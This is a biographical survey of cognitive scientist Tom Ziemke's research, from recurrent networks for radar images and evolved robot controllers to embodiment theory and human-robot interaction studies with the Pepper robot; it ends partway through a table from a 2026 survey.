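# Tom Ziemke: a career in cognitive science, robotics and human-robot interaction

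## Who is Tom Ziemke, and how did he come to cognitive science?

Tom Ziemke (born 1969) is a cognitive scientist who studies how people interpret robots, automated vehicles and other AI systems. Earlier, he built robot models of cognition. According to Linköping University's page *Tom Ziemke*, he has been the university's Professor of Cognitive Systems since 2016 and heads the Cognition & Interaction Lab (COIN), part of the Department of Computer and Information Science. ELLIIT, a research network of four Swedish universities, partly funds the chair, according to its *Robots becoming part of everyday life*.

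Ziemke's background is in computer science and informatics. In a March 2025 interview, ELLIIT's *Meet the recruited faculty Tom Ziemke*, he says he first worked with neural networks a little more than thirty years earlier, which puts it in the first half of the 1990s. He published on radar images between 1995 and 1997 and on robot control from 1996. The University of Sheffield awarded him a doctorate in 2000. By 2001 he was assistant professor of computer science at the University of Skövde, in south-west Sweden, and by 2002 he was Professor of Cognitive Science there. He took up the Linköping chair in July 2016, at first alongside his Skövde post. ServDes2020's *Tom Ziemke*, his biography for a design conference in February 2021, still lists both professorships.

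Ziemke changed research subjects more often than employers. The author database CSAuthors lists at least 144 of his papers from 1996 to 2025 on its page *Tom Ziemke*, and their titles fall into rough periods. Embodiment and robot learning dominate the years around 2000. A run of papers on information fusion (combining data from many sensors and databases to support a decision) begins in 2005, and another on emotion in organisms and robots begins in 2006. Robot-assisted therapy for children with autism appears in 2012 and leads into the European project DREAM, which ended in 2019. Since about 2017, most of the titles concern how people interact with robots and self-driving vehicles. In the interview, Ziemke says his research has "drifted".

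### Four terms

Cognitive science is the joint study of perception, memory, reasoning and other mental abilities by psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers, linguists and neuroscientists. In its classical form, it treated thinking as computation that a suitable program could carry out on any hardware, so it developed closely with AI. Ziemke has come to think the two fields are too close. In his October talk *AI and cognitive science need a divorce*, Ziemke (2024) argued that people are confused about how the two relate, and that AI and human cognition differ fundamentally and should complement each other.

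Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body and acting with it, not only on computation in a brain or program. Ziemke's *Are Robots Embodied?* gives the example of a wheeled robot that Henrik Lund and colleagues built to respond to the calling song of crickets. They set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, and this spacing helped pick out the right sound frequencies, so the robot needed less internal processing. Situated cognition is the related view that thinking takes place in, and is shaped by, an agent's ongoing interaction with its physical and social environment.

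Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people perceive, understand and deal with robots, and how to design robots with this in mind. Much of the field concerns a habit that Ziemke describes in the ELLIIT interview. People attribute human-like perception, beliefs and goals to social robots, chatbots and automated vehicles, much as they do to animals, and the very different bodies of these systems have surprisingly little effect on this.

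The fourth term needs a little more explanation because his career starts with it. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the desired outputs. In a plain feedforward network, activity runs only from input to output, so the same input always produces the same result. A recurrent neural network feeds its earlier internal activity back into its later processing. This gives it a form of memory, so the same input can produce different results depending on what came before.

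### Radar images

The interview and Ziemke's author biographies do not include where he took his first degrees or the year he came to Skövde. His publications in the CSAuthors list begin in 1996 with "Radar image segmentation using recurrent artificial neural networks" in *Pattern Recognition Letters*, followed in 1997 by "Radar Image Segmentation Using Self-Adapting Recurrent Networks" in the *International Journal of Neural Systems*. He also co-wrote at least one earlier piece, Ziemke and Athley (1995). A 2004 paper on finding oil spills in satellite radar images, in *Proceedings, XXth congress (Part 7)*, cites it and the 1996 article among previous uses of neural networks for oil-spill detection.

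Segmenting an image means dividing it into regions and identifying each one. In a radar image of the sea, that means deciding which measurements belong to open water, an oil slick, the coast or a ship. Oil flattens the small waves that reflect a radar beam, so a slick shows up as a dark patch. Calm water can look dark too, so a single dark measurement is weak evidence of oil, and the measurements around it have to be considered as well.

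A recurrent network is attractive for this job because, if it receives the image bit by bit, its internal state carries a trace of the measurements it has already processed, which it can use to classify the next one. A feedforward network can use the surrounding measurements only if it receives them all at once as input. The 2004 paper separates earlier work that used side-looking airborne radar (SLAR), in which an aircraft scans the sea to its side line by line, from work on classifying dark objects. Ziemke's work seems to have used SLAR, judging by the order of the paper's references.

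Gallego et al. (2019) also applied a recurrent network to airborne radar. Their much larger design, built on long short-term memory units, separated coast, oil spills and ships in SLAR data using only a few scan lines. This isn't evidence that they drew on Ziemke's work, but it does suggest that memory across scan lines was a sensible goal in the mid-1990s, when the available networks were tiny.

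### The same network in a robot

The phrase "self-adapting recurrent networks" in the 1997 radar title had already appeared in the title of a 1996 conference paper on robots, "Towards Autonomous Robot Control via Self-Adapting Recurrent Networks". In a companion paper of October 1996, *Towards adaptive perception in autonomous robots using second-order recurrent networks*, Ziemke (1996) splits the controller into two sub-networks. A function network links the robot's sensors to its motors. A context network above it keeps changing the weights on the sensory inputs, so that the same percept can lead to different actions in different contexts. Ziemke tested the controller on a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled research robot, in several action-selection experiments, where the robot has to pick the right behaviour for the circumstances.

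Robots need this because different situations often produce identical readings from their few sensors, a problem researchers call perceptual aliasing. In a later experiment, from 1999, Ziemke trained a robot to avoid objects in one part of its environment and to hit identical objects in another. The robot couldn't tell from its sensor reading of an object which rule applied, so it had to remember where it was.

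A network can hold that kind of memory in two ways. The usual one, first-order feedback, returns the activity of some units to the network as extra input at the next time step, and the robot of 1999 solved its task like this. Second-order (or higher-order) feedback changes the weights instead. The fullest account of how this works is by Ziemke and Thieme, in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, which appeared in 2002. They start from the sequential cascaded network, a design by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack from 1987. In simplified notation, two equations describe it:

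(output, state) at time t = f( W(t) · (input, 1) )

W(t+1) = V · (state, 1)

The first line is the function network. It multiplies the sensor readings by the current weights W and passes the result through a function f that squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. The added 1 gives each unit a constant push, or bias. The outputs drive the motors, and the extra state units summarize the network's situation. The second line is the context network, whose own weights V stay fixed after training. It uses the state to compute the function network's weights for the next step. The robot therefore retains information such as "light on the right" through a change in its reflexes rather than as a stored record.

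Ziemke extended Pollack's scheme with a decision unit. The context network rewrites W only when this unit's activation reaches 0.5. Otherwise, the robot keeps its current reflexes.

In one of the 2002 experiments, for example, a simulated Khepera robot drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passes a light on its left or right, and must turn towards the opposite side at the junction. Ziemke and Thieme evolved the controllers in simulation instead of programming a solution. Simulated evolution is a standard method in adaptive robotics, which studies robots that acquire behaviour through learning or evolution. Each generation had 100 controllers, the 20 fittest became the parents of the next, and the process ran for 1,000 generations.

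In the controller they analysed, a light on the left changed nothing. The robot drove on to the far wall of the junction, where its proximity sensors made it turn right, which was correct. A light on the right raised the activity of one state unit over a few time steps, until the decision unit switched on and the context network rewrote the weights. The left motor's bias went from positive to negative. From then on the robot tended to drift left, followed the left-hand wall round the corner and reached the goal.

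Ziemke and Thieme argue that this is short-term memory without an internal stand-in for the thing remembered. The argument is stronger for a harder maze, where the light did not trigger the change of weights in three of the four situations. The new weights fitted what the robot was about to do, and it would be odd to say that they represented the light or the side it had been on. In the simpler maze, however, the light does trigger the change, and a defender of representations could call the new bias a record of it. Ziemke and Thieme speak only of representation in the traditional sense, where an inner item corresponds to an outer one, and they present their networks as very rough abstractions of anything biological.

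They also concede that, in principle, whatever a first-order network can compute, some second-order network can compute too, and vice versa. The case for the self-adapting design therefore depends on how easy it is to train and understand. In the simplest maze, where the robot had to turn towards the light, it needed no memory. The evolved controller never activated its decision unit and still found the goal by following a wall or turning at one.

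That last result may be the most telling for a computer scientist interested in the mind. A robot's output moves the robot and so affects what it senses next, whereas a network that segments an image has no effect on that image or on the next measurement. The maze's walls and the robot's wheels can therefore provide part of the solution to a task. Explaining why the robot succeeds requires describing the network, the body and the maze together, and proponents of situated and embodied cognition make a similar claim about people and animals.

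### Sheffield and the doctorate

Ziemke gave the Department of Computer Science at Sheffield as his address in the October 1996 paper, so he had a place there about four years before he finished his doctorate. His thesis, from 2000, is titled "Situated Neuro-Robotics and Interactive Cognition". The author note to the 2002 article gives the title and university, and *Are Robots Embodied?* lists the year and department in its references.

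The thesis title joins his two interests, robots controlled by neural networks and a theory of cognition as interaction. Ziemke's later citations of the thesis indicate some of its content. He cites it for the complaint that "situatedness", a word everybody in the field was using, is far from well defined, and for a discussion of how far robots had come towards organising themselves through learning and artificial evolution. He also draws on it, among other writings, for the strictest idea of embodiment he considers, that only living bodies can support cognition. So by 2000 Ziemke, who engineered robot controllers, was already asking whether any existing kind of robot could have a mind. In *Are Robots Embodied?* he answers that with current technology it could not, though robots might be very powerful tools for modelling the minds of others.

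Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who worked on neural networks and robot learning, is the Sheffield professor whose name appears most often with Ziemke's in these years. The two published together from 1998, mainly on what separates robots from living organisms, and Ziemke thanks Sharkey in *Are Robots Embodied?* for discussions that "contributed much" to the paper. Sharkey may well have supervised Ziemke's thesis, but the acknowledgement doesn't mention supervision and the 2002 author note names no supervisor.

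The Sheffield dates also do not establish when he arrived in Skövde, since a doctoral student can work in one country while registered in another. The Knowledge Foundation in Stockholm supported his work of 2001 and 2002 under grant 1507/97. The last two digits appear to be a year, which would mean his funding in Sweden goes back to 1997.

By the time of the 2002 article, he was Professor of Cognitive Science in a department of computer science. The author note lists his main interest as the mechanisms of "enactive, embodied cognition" and no longer mentions radar. The enactive approach is the theory that mind arises from the self-maintaining organisation of living beings and their active dealings with the world.

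## What did he work on at Skövde, and with whom?

Ziemke became full professor of cognitive science at Skövde sometime between 2001 and October 2002, when the author note to an article he wrote with Mikael Thieme gave his new title.

It is less clear which research groups he led. His slides from July 2005, *Integrating Cognition, Emotion and Autonomy* (Ziemke, 2005), list the Skövde Cognition & AI Lab first among the partners in a planned European project. He presented the project, so he probably led the lab, but neither the slides nor his author notes of 2002 and 2005 name its head. His joint papers also don't show which of his younger co-authors were his doctoral students.

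### A maze with two lights

Thieme took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Skövde and then worked there as a lecturer. He and Ziemke studied delayed response tasks, in which an animal or robot receives a cue and must act on it after a delay. Psychologists use these tasks to investigate short-term memory. Recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people show activity in the prefrontal cortex that lasts through the delay, and researchers commonly treat this activity as a memory that represents the cue.

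Ziemke and Thieme thought this evidence was one-sided, because electrodes and scanners measure the activity of neurons. Changes in the connections between neurons are harder to observe, so scientists know less about what those changes contribute. Activity and connection changes are equally easy to model in a simulated network.

Their best evidence that changed connections can serve as memory comes from the hardest of their six mazes. The robot, a simulated Khepera, passed two lights before the first junction, where it had to turn towards the side of the first light. At any second junction, it had to turn away from the side of the second light. The robot had eight infrared proximity sensors, two light sensors and two wheels, and the simulator added random errors of up to 10% to its distance readings and motor speeds. A controller's score was the number of situations it solved, up to 20, before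 it touched a wall, entered a dead end or needed more than 400 time steps.

The evolved robot first drives straight ahead. If the first light is on the left, the light slows the right wheel and the robot circles away from the junction until it faces a wall. The front-left proximity sensor then activates a state unit, which switches on the decision unit. The context network then sets weights that make the robot follow the left-hand wall to the goal, regardless of where the second light was.

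If the first light is on the right and the second on the left, the robot turns round only at the second. During the turn, it detects the first light again while facing the wall. Two state units are then active at once, and the context network computes different weights, which make the robot turn right at junctions. With both lights on the right, the robot never turns back. The wall at the first junction triggers the change, and the robot follows the left-hand wall from there.

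Three of the four combinations of lights lead to the same new weights, so nobody could tell from those weights where the lights had been. Some of the missing information is in the robot's position and heading when the weights change. This is good evidence that a robot can solve such a task without storing a record of the cue, though it comes from one successful controller that Ziemke and Thieme chose as representative.

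### Driving blind

The next experiment came out of a collaboration with Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University with doctorates in philosophy and physiology. Dan-Anders Jirenhed ran it in autumn 2001 while he worked at Skövde, and later became a doctoral student in Lund. *Internal simulation of perception* (Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow, 2005) starts from an experiment by Lee and Thompson in which people looked round a room, put on blindfolds, and then walked to marked spots, avoided obstacles and threw objects at targets almost as accurately as with their eyes open.

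The traditional explanation is that people consult an internal map. Hesslow's simulation hypothesis does without one. It assumes that the brain can prepare a movement without carrying it out, can reactivate its sensory areas without a stimulus, and can predict what a movement would lead it to sense. Linked together, these abilities produce a chain that never has to pass through the outside world:

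sensory activity → prepared movement → predicted sensory activity → next prepared movement → …

The first attempt to build this into a robot failed. In *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke evolved recurrent networks that steered a simulated Khepera robot along corridors and predicted its next sensor readings. They then cut off the sensors for ten time steps at a time and used the predictions as input instead. The robot missed turns or turned the wrong way. Its proximity sensors reached only about 55 millimetres, roughly its own diameter, so the front ones rarely registered anything. A network that always predicted "no change" for them was nearly always right, but wrong when a turn was due.

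For the new experiments, the three researchers gave the robot a simulated sensor with a range of about 30 centimetres and ten input values. They put it in a loop of four equal corridors with a rod beyond the end of each. The robot could see the rods but not the walls. They also stopped rewarding accurate predictions.

They evolved two feedforward networks, one after the other. The sensorimotor network turned the ten sensor values into two wheel speeds by way of five hidden units. Its score at each time step was

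f = v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r|

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels, from 0 (full speed backwards) through 0.5 (standing still) to 1 (full speed forwards). This equals twice the speed of the slower wheel, so the way to a high score is to drive fast and straight. The prediction network took the sensor values and wheel speeds and produced the next ten sensor values. It earned its score by the same formula, while the robot drove on predictions alone.

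In the main example, the robot drove one round with its sensors on and a second round blind. It followed almost the same path for the whole blind round, which had four turns and lasted more than 100 time steps. But the predictions looked very different from the real sensor readings. With the sensors on, one hidden unit controlled the turns. When the rod went out of sight, that unit became less active and the robot turned right for five steps. In the blind round, the unit stayed fully on, two others steered, and each turn took four steps.

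The mismatch arose because the predictions had to keep changing during a turn. While the seeing robot turns, its sensor values stay the same for several steps, until the next rod appears. A feedforward network has no memory, so a blind robot that reproduced those unchanging values would never stop turning. Changing predictions let it, in effect, count the steps.

Ziemke and colleagues ask whether this is a simulation of perception. They suggest that the hidden units may be a better place to look for a resemblance, and leave the question open. There is good reason to doubt that it is. A robot can get round four equal corridors with a fixed rhythm of straights and turns, and the score depended only on the driving, so evolution may have produced little more than a timer. Many of the blind runs also eventually led to collisions. But some of the mistakes were small. In one run the robot turned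 too early, and when the researchers let it continue in a world without walls, it still traced the shape of the corridors quite accurately.

In *On the role(s) of modelling in cognitive science* (2008), Ziemke and the cognitive scientist Anthony Morse later considered what such models can prove. They separated models that test whether a theory is sufficient to account for something from models that test whether it is necessary. By this distinction, the maze robot tests necessity, since it manages without a stand-in for the cue. The blind robot tests whether step-by-step prediction is sufficient for acting without senses, and prediction sometimes was sufficient in a very simple world.

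### Five notions of embodiment

Both robots existed only in a simulator, so it isn't obvious whether they had bodies. In *Are Robots Embodied?*, Ziemke found five accounts in the literature of what counts as a body.

| Notion | What it requires | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | The system and its environment can change each other's states | Almost anything, including software |
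| Historical | A history of such interaction has shaped the system | Living things, and perhaps programs that organized themselves |
| Physical | A physical body | Any real robot, and any rock |
| Organismoid (organism-like) | A body that shares some of an organism's form or senses | Animals, humanoid robots, the cricket robot |
| Organismic | A living body that produces and maintains itself | Organisms only |

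The list runs roughly from the loosest notion to the strictest. Neither historical nor physical embodiment requires the other, since a program can have a history without a body, and a rock has a body but hasn't adapted to anything. Organismic embodiment requires both a history and a body.

The loosest notion of embodiment is so broad that it covers things few cognitive scientists would want to study. Tom Quick and Kerstin Dautenhahn tried to define embodiment precisely in 1999. In their definition, a system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some states of each can disturb the other. They applied it to a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, which counts as embodied because the wind wears at the rock and the rock diverts the wind.

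A definition of embodiment that covers every object with a surface cannot help explain why some objects think. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to give a definition that excluded such trivial cases. Requiring a physical body does not exclude them, because a rock outcrop has one. Requiring sensors and motors works better, but Ziemke doubted that anyone could say exactly how a sensor differs from any other channel through which the world affects an object.

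He gave most space to the strictest notion, which came from his earlier work with Noel Sharkey. It goes back to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who observed that a watchmaker makes the parts of a watch first and then fits them together, whereas a newt grows outwards from a single cell and is a working whole at every stage. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later called systems like the newt "autopoietic", meaning that their processes continually produce the components that carry them out. A car or a robot is "allopoietic", because processes outside it make its parts.

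Robots that learn and evolve seem closer to living organisms than other machines do, and Ziemke took this seriously. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had evolved whole robot bodies by 2000, and CSAuthors lists a 2005 paper by Ziemke on evolving controllers, bodies and environments together. But he pointed out that Lipson and Pollack evolved their robots in a computer. The finished design then went into a body that did not grow. The designers also decided what counted as success, so a robot that adapted badly got a low score by their standards, whereas an organism that adapts badly may die.

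### Could a robot mean anything?

Sharkey and Ziemke (2001), in *Mechanistic versus phenomenal embodiment*, connected this to an older dispute. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese locked in a room, answering Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating the symbols. People outside might think the person understood Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and rejected what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He accepted weak AI, which uses computers as tools for studying minds. Because Searle objected partly that programs have no causal connection to the world, robots with sensors and motors looked like a possible answer.

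According to Baxter (2007), Sharkey and Ziemke placed two types of embodiment at opposite ends of a continuum in their paper *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment*, and asked whether either could give existing robots a mind. Mechanistic embodiment is that of a machine that senses and acts, which an observer can describe completely from outside. Phenomenal embodiment is that of a subject, for whom the world looks and feels a certain way. Today's robots have the mechanistic kind, so Ziemke held that Searle's criticism still applied to them. Their internal states had meaning for the people who built and watched them.

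Ziemke and Jessica Lindblom, a colleague at Skövde, explored the idea that a robot might acquire meaning from other people, as children do. Their paper *Social Situatedness* draws on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later inside the child. His example was pointing. A child reaches for something and fails, an adult treats the movement as a request, and in time the child makes the movement on purpose, now aimed at the adult.

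Vygotsky thought only humans could learn in this way. Lindblom and Ziemke cite evidence against him from apes that grew up among people, such as Kanzi, a bonobo who learned about 240 signs, at first by being present while researchers trained his mother. They also describe two humanoid robots, Cog and Infanoid, whose builders hoped the robots might learn in a similar way through long contact with human caregivers.

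Drawing on such projects, the linguist Jordan Zlatev argued in 2001 that there is no good reason to treat meaning as exclusively biological, so a robot with a human-like body, upbringing and pattern of interaction might come to have it. This is a direct objection to organismic embodiment, because if meaning comes from development, it should not matter what the body is made of.

Lindblom and Ziemke note that in these robots only the software develops, while the body stays as its builders made it. Ziemke returned to the question in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (Ziemke, 2002), whose title echoes Zlatev's. He concluded that humanoid robotics was still weak AI, producing models of minds rather than actual minds. This answers Zlatev about the robots of the time but does not rule out a future robot of the kind he had in mind.

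Tom Froese, then at the University of Sussex, and Ziemke gave the more general answer in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). They grant that embodied AI had produced robust, flexible robots, but they argue that designers still decide what is good or bad for these robots, for example by writing the formula that scores their behaviour. A robot can pursue a goal set this way very well without anything being at stake for it. On their account, things matter to an organism because it has to keep producing itself and can fail.

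Froese and Ziemke derive two requirements from this. A system must have constitutive autonomy, which means that it generates and maintains its own identity as a system. It must also have adaptivity, which means that it monitors how close it is to breaking down and changes how it interacts with the environment accordingly. Engineers would therefore have to create conditions in which such an agent could form and sustain itself, rather than just build it and install its goals.

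The weak point is the step from self-maintenance to meaning. A functionalist, who holds that thought is computation whatever carries it out, can accept everything Froese and Ziemke say about organisms and still deny that a mind needs a metabolism. Froese and Ziemke would reply that a goal written by someone else remains that person's goal. This is persuasive about a robot with a fixed scoring formula, but less so about one that could revise its own goals.

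Froese himself later worked on a version that may need less biology. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) consider artificial agents whose values and norms come from stable, self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting. They acknowledge that engineers have so far struggled to give artificial agents an organism's sensitivity to what is relevant in its situation.

### Emotion and bodily regulation

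ICEA (Integrating Cognition, Emotion and Autonomy), the European project in Ziemke's 2005 slides, was based on the idea that if things matter to organisms because they have to stay alive, a robot model of the mind should include something like hunger and fear. The project ran from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009, according to *ICEA*, a page from its Italian partner, ISTC-CNR. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a Skövde address for the coordinating organization but no person's name. Ziemke very probably coordinated the project, since he presented the proposal.

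His slides draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who describes emotions as bodily reactions that help keep an organism alive and well, and feelings as the brain's images of those reactions. The brain can also produce these images without the reactions, and so anticipate how the body would respond to an action. This resembles Hesslow's hypothesis, but concerns the inside of the body instead of the world outside.

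The partners chose the rat as their model because scientists already knew a lot about its brain and because a four-year project could hope to imitate it. They planned about 100 person-years of work, with about 80% going to computer models and robots and about 10% to experiments with rats. They planned to build a rat-like robot with movable whiskers, as well as a free simulator in which the robot also had a metabolism. Another robot was to run on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electricity.

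Ziemke returned to these cells in several papers, including one from 2011 about a robot with a "living core". Such a robot stops running if it doesn't find food, so it has at least one need that doesn't depend on anyone's scoring. It still falls short of organismic embodiment because, although the bacteria are alive, the rest of the robot doesn't make or repair itself.

Several people at Skövde worked on this. Ziemke published *The Role of Internal States in the Emergence of Motivation and Preference* with Carlos Herrera Pérez and Alberto Montebelli in 2007. Robert Lowe, a senior lecturer in cognitive science at Skövde according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Robert Lowe*, co-authored their 2009 survey of emotion in organisms and robots.

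Another European project, ROSSI, dealt with communication between people and robots. In *ROSSI*, Ziemke, Borghi and colleagues asked how differences in the ability to sense and move affect this communication. If people understand the word "grasp" partly through having hands, a robot without hands may not share the concept. The University of Bologna coordinated the project from March 2008 to October 2011, according to CORDIS's *Emergence of communication in RObots through Sensorimotor and Social Interaction*.

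### Information fusion and the sea

Ziemke also did more applied research at Skövde, on information fusion. In this work he returned to monitoring the sea, this time for ships that behave oddly. In 2008, he published *Visual Analytics for the Detection of Anomalous Maritime Behavior* with Maria Riveiro and Göran Falkman. Coastal surveillance produces far more ship tracks than an operator can follow, and most of them are harmless. One solution is to have a program learn what normal traffic looks like and flag the exceptions.

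Another of Ziemke's 2008 papers used self-organizing maps, which group similar observations, and Gaussian mixture models, which estimate how probable a new observation is given the earlier ones. A ship with an improbable combination of position, speed and course would then stand out. It might just be a fishing boat or a ship avoiding a storm, so an operator has to judge whether the alarm is suspicious. Interactive displays can show the operator what the program classifies as normal.

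The operator's role also connects this applied work to theory. In 2006 and 2012, Ziemke wrote about information fusion as distributed cognition. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed this approach, which studies people and their equipment as a single cognitive system. In an aircraft, that system includes the pilots and the cockpit instruments. In a surveillance centre, it includes the sensors, the software, the display and the person who decides whether to send a patrol boat.

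## How did he move to Linköping and to the study of how people understand robots?

Ziemke began studying how people understand robots before he moved to Linköping. His first paper that is clearly about people dealing with robots dates from 2012, when he was at Skövde. He took up the chair at Linköping in 2016.

### From robots to the people who watch them

The 2012 paper was about robot-assisted therapy for autism, and its title includes the phrase "(partially) autonomous control". Researchers often run social robots by remote control, with an operator choosing what the robot does next. Partial autonomy would let the robot make some of those choices.

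The European project DREAM developed this idea. The titles of two of Ziemke's papers, from 2017 and 2019, describe a "supervised autonomous" system, roughly one in which the robot acts by itself while a therapist oversees it. Six universities worked on DREAM, according to ELLIIT, as did the company SoftBank Robotics. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's data for use in further research on autism, and Ziemke is one of its twenty authors.

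In an article, ELLIIT credits Ziemke and his colleagues with showing that social robots can be useful in therapy for children with autism. The article is weak evidence for how much the robot added, because it gives no figures and no comparison with therapy without a robot, and because ELLIIT helps pay for Ziemke's chair.

In 2014, Ziemke answered the title of his older paper, *Are Robots Embodied?*, with a new one, *Robots are not Embodied!* He argued that in most embodied AI, the body is only an interface. Sensors delivered data and motors carried out commands, but the processing in between was as computational as it had been 30 or 40 years earlier. He therefore saw good reasons to say that the robots of the day were not embodied in any sense that would allow something close to human cognition.

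He added that this had consequences for social interaction between people and robots. If he was right, people who treat a robot as if it too perceives the world are making a mistake, and psychologists can study how and when they make it.

In a 2025 interview with ELLIIT, Ziemke said human-robot interaction had been his subject for the last 10 to 15 years, which puts the start between 2010 and 2015. The paper titles in CSAuthors allow a rough check, though many entries have no title. None of the 30 titled papers from before 2012 is clearly about how people deal with robots, although the ROSSI project already touched on this. Two of the ten from 2012 to 2016 are, as are 16 of the 18 from 2017 to 2024, counting self-driving vehicles, drones and virtual agents as robots. So the shift began at Skövde, as his account implies, but human-robot interaction became his main subject only after he moved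 to Linköping.

### Two chairs and a new group

It is unclear when Ziemke's chair at Skövde ended. The ServDes2020 biography lists both chairs, but it may have been out of date by February 2021, since *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) gives only Linköping as his address in September 2020.

In November 2021, his lab at Linköping, COIN, had seven faculty members including himself, according to Linköping University's *Members of the Cognition & Interaction Lab*. One also worked at the Swedish Defence Research Agency and another at a centre for disaster medicine. Four of the lab's doctoral students worked outside the university, two of them at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. The group's social robotics research covered humanoid robots, robot pets, virtual agents and automated vehicles, according to the university's *Social Robotics*.

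His closest collaborator there has been Sam Thellman, who completed a doctorate in October 2021 on social robots as "intentional agents" and is now an assistant professor at Linköping. The two presented a poster on social attitudes to robots in New York in August 2016, according to Linköping University's *Publications*. Since conferences select posters well in advance, Thellman and Ziemke had probably started working together before Ziemke's appointment. In September 2016, they and two colleagues, Annika Silvervarg and Agneta Gulz, who were both later on COIN's faculty list, presented a comparison of physical and virtual agents.

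Sofia Thunberg wrote a bachelor's thesis at Linköping in 2017 on the social influence of different humanoid robots and then became Ziemke's doctoral student. In autumn 2018 she studied how passengers at Stockholm Central Station interacted with Pepper, a humanoid robot that answered their questions. In an interview with Isaksson (2020), she asked how a robot can show someone in a room that it has seen them. Thellman and Ziemke were working on the same problem from the human side.

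### What does the robot know?

People often predict what others will do from what they believe the others have noticed. A pedestrian who thinks a driver has seen them expects the car to slow down. This works with a robot only if people can tell what it has perceived, which is hard to judge from its appearance. It may have large eyes but no working camera, or it may detect things behind a wall without having a face.

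Thellman and Ziemke call this the perceptual belief problem. They argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that it is a significant, difficult and unique problem for social robotics. If people can't judge what a robot knows about its surroundings, they will struggle to talk with it about nearby objects or to make sense of its explanations.

Their 2020 experiments were an early attempt to measure the problem. In the basic version, participants watched a video in which Pepper saw a ball go into one of two baskets. Someone then drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the other basket. When asked where the ball was, Pepper would point to a basket. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, because an agent that missed the switch should point to the wrong basket. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at one of Pepper's arms before it moved, so they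 did not have to say what they thought Pepper knew.

With a blackout curtain, 11 of 13 usable glances went to the arm on the side of the original basket. Most of these participants apparently assumed that Pepper could not see through it. With a transparent shower curtain, the glances split six to four, which is no better than chance. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people judge an unfamiliar robot by human standards. The result with the shower curtain fits this conclusion less well, because anyone who credited Pepper with human eyesight should have expected it to see the switch. But ten glances are enough to show only a very large effect.

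In the second experiment, the containers had lids and made distinctive sounds, so a person behind the blackout curtain could have located the ball by listening. All eight usable glances went to the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke take this to mean that everyone expected the robot to recognize the sounds and draw the right conclusion. They report in the results section that it was the left arm, which in this experiment would mean the opposite. "Left" is probably an error, since the rest of the paper depends on participants expecting Pepper to hear the switch.

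The third experiment tested whether people learn when the robot behaves unexpectedly. The participants from the first experiment kept watching as Pepper pointed correctly despite the blackout curtain, or wrongly despite the transparent one. On the first trial, only 6 of 23 glances were correct. The share rose to 64% on the second trial and then stayed around 70 to 75%, so most of the improvement came after people had seen the robot act once.

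What they learned is less certain. The ball moved left to right on one trial and right to left on the next, so the correct arm alternated too. A participant could have noticed that pattern without forming any view about Pepper's eyesight.

In the fourth experiment, 32 people first read a sentence about the robot's abilities, for example that it could see through structures opaque to humans, and 33 people did not. The glances of those who read the sentence were correct 63% of the time, compared with 44% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sentence did help with the blackout curtain, where the gap was 42 percentage points. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may be of limited use, but the data are about as consistent with a moderate benefit as with no benefit.

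The study involved 155 people, but on average only 38% of them gave a usable glance in each trial. The robot in the videos could not see at all, so the participants' mistakes are hypothetical, meaning that they would have been wrong about a robot with unusual senses. The study best supports the idea that people bring human expectations to a new robot and can correct their predictions quickly when they see it behave differently. Thellman and Ziemke say they do not know whether the results hold for other robots or for real encounters, though they expect them to.

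Later work looked at second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about someone else's mental state. In an online experiment, also with 155 participants, people watched a person try to trick Pepper by moving a ball while the robot looked away. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf report that 19% explained the robot's behaviour by a second-order belief, that the person was deceiving it. They argue that robots cannot form such beliefs in any functional sense.

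The participants who made this attribution were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation over resources. This suggests that what people think a robot believes affects how they treat it. But participants made the attribution themselves, so those who made it may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, people who readily suspect deceit may also be more likely to reject a bad offer.

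### Do people think robots really have minds?

Someone can predict that the robot Pepper will point left "because it thinks the ball is there" without believing that Pepper really thinks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and held that the prediction is the same whether or not the beliefs are real. Thellman and Ziemke similarly held that ordinary people use mental states to explain robots "without reflecting on the reality of those states".

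Datteri (2025), who quotes this remark, made people's assumptions about that reality a separate research topic. Datteri defines attributing a belief to a robot as believing that the robot has it. This is stricter than the usual definition of mental state attribution in Ziemke's field, which covers any use of beliefs and goals to describe or predict a system. Under Datteri's definition, someone who says Pepper "thinks" something merely for convenience has not attributed a belief to it.

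In the pilot study *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), including Datteri and Ziemke, asked 66 people in Sweden whether robots have thoughts and intentions. Participants could answer yes, no or don't know, first for today's robots and then for robots in principle, including future ones.

| Position | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Robots lack thoughts and intentions | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |
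| Don't know | 16 (24%) | 20 (30%) |
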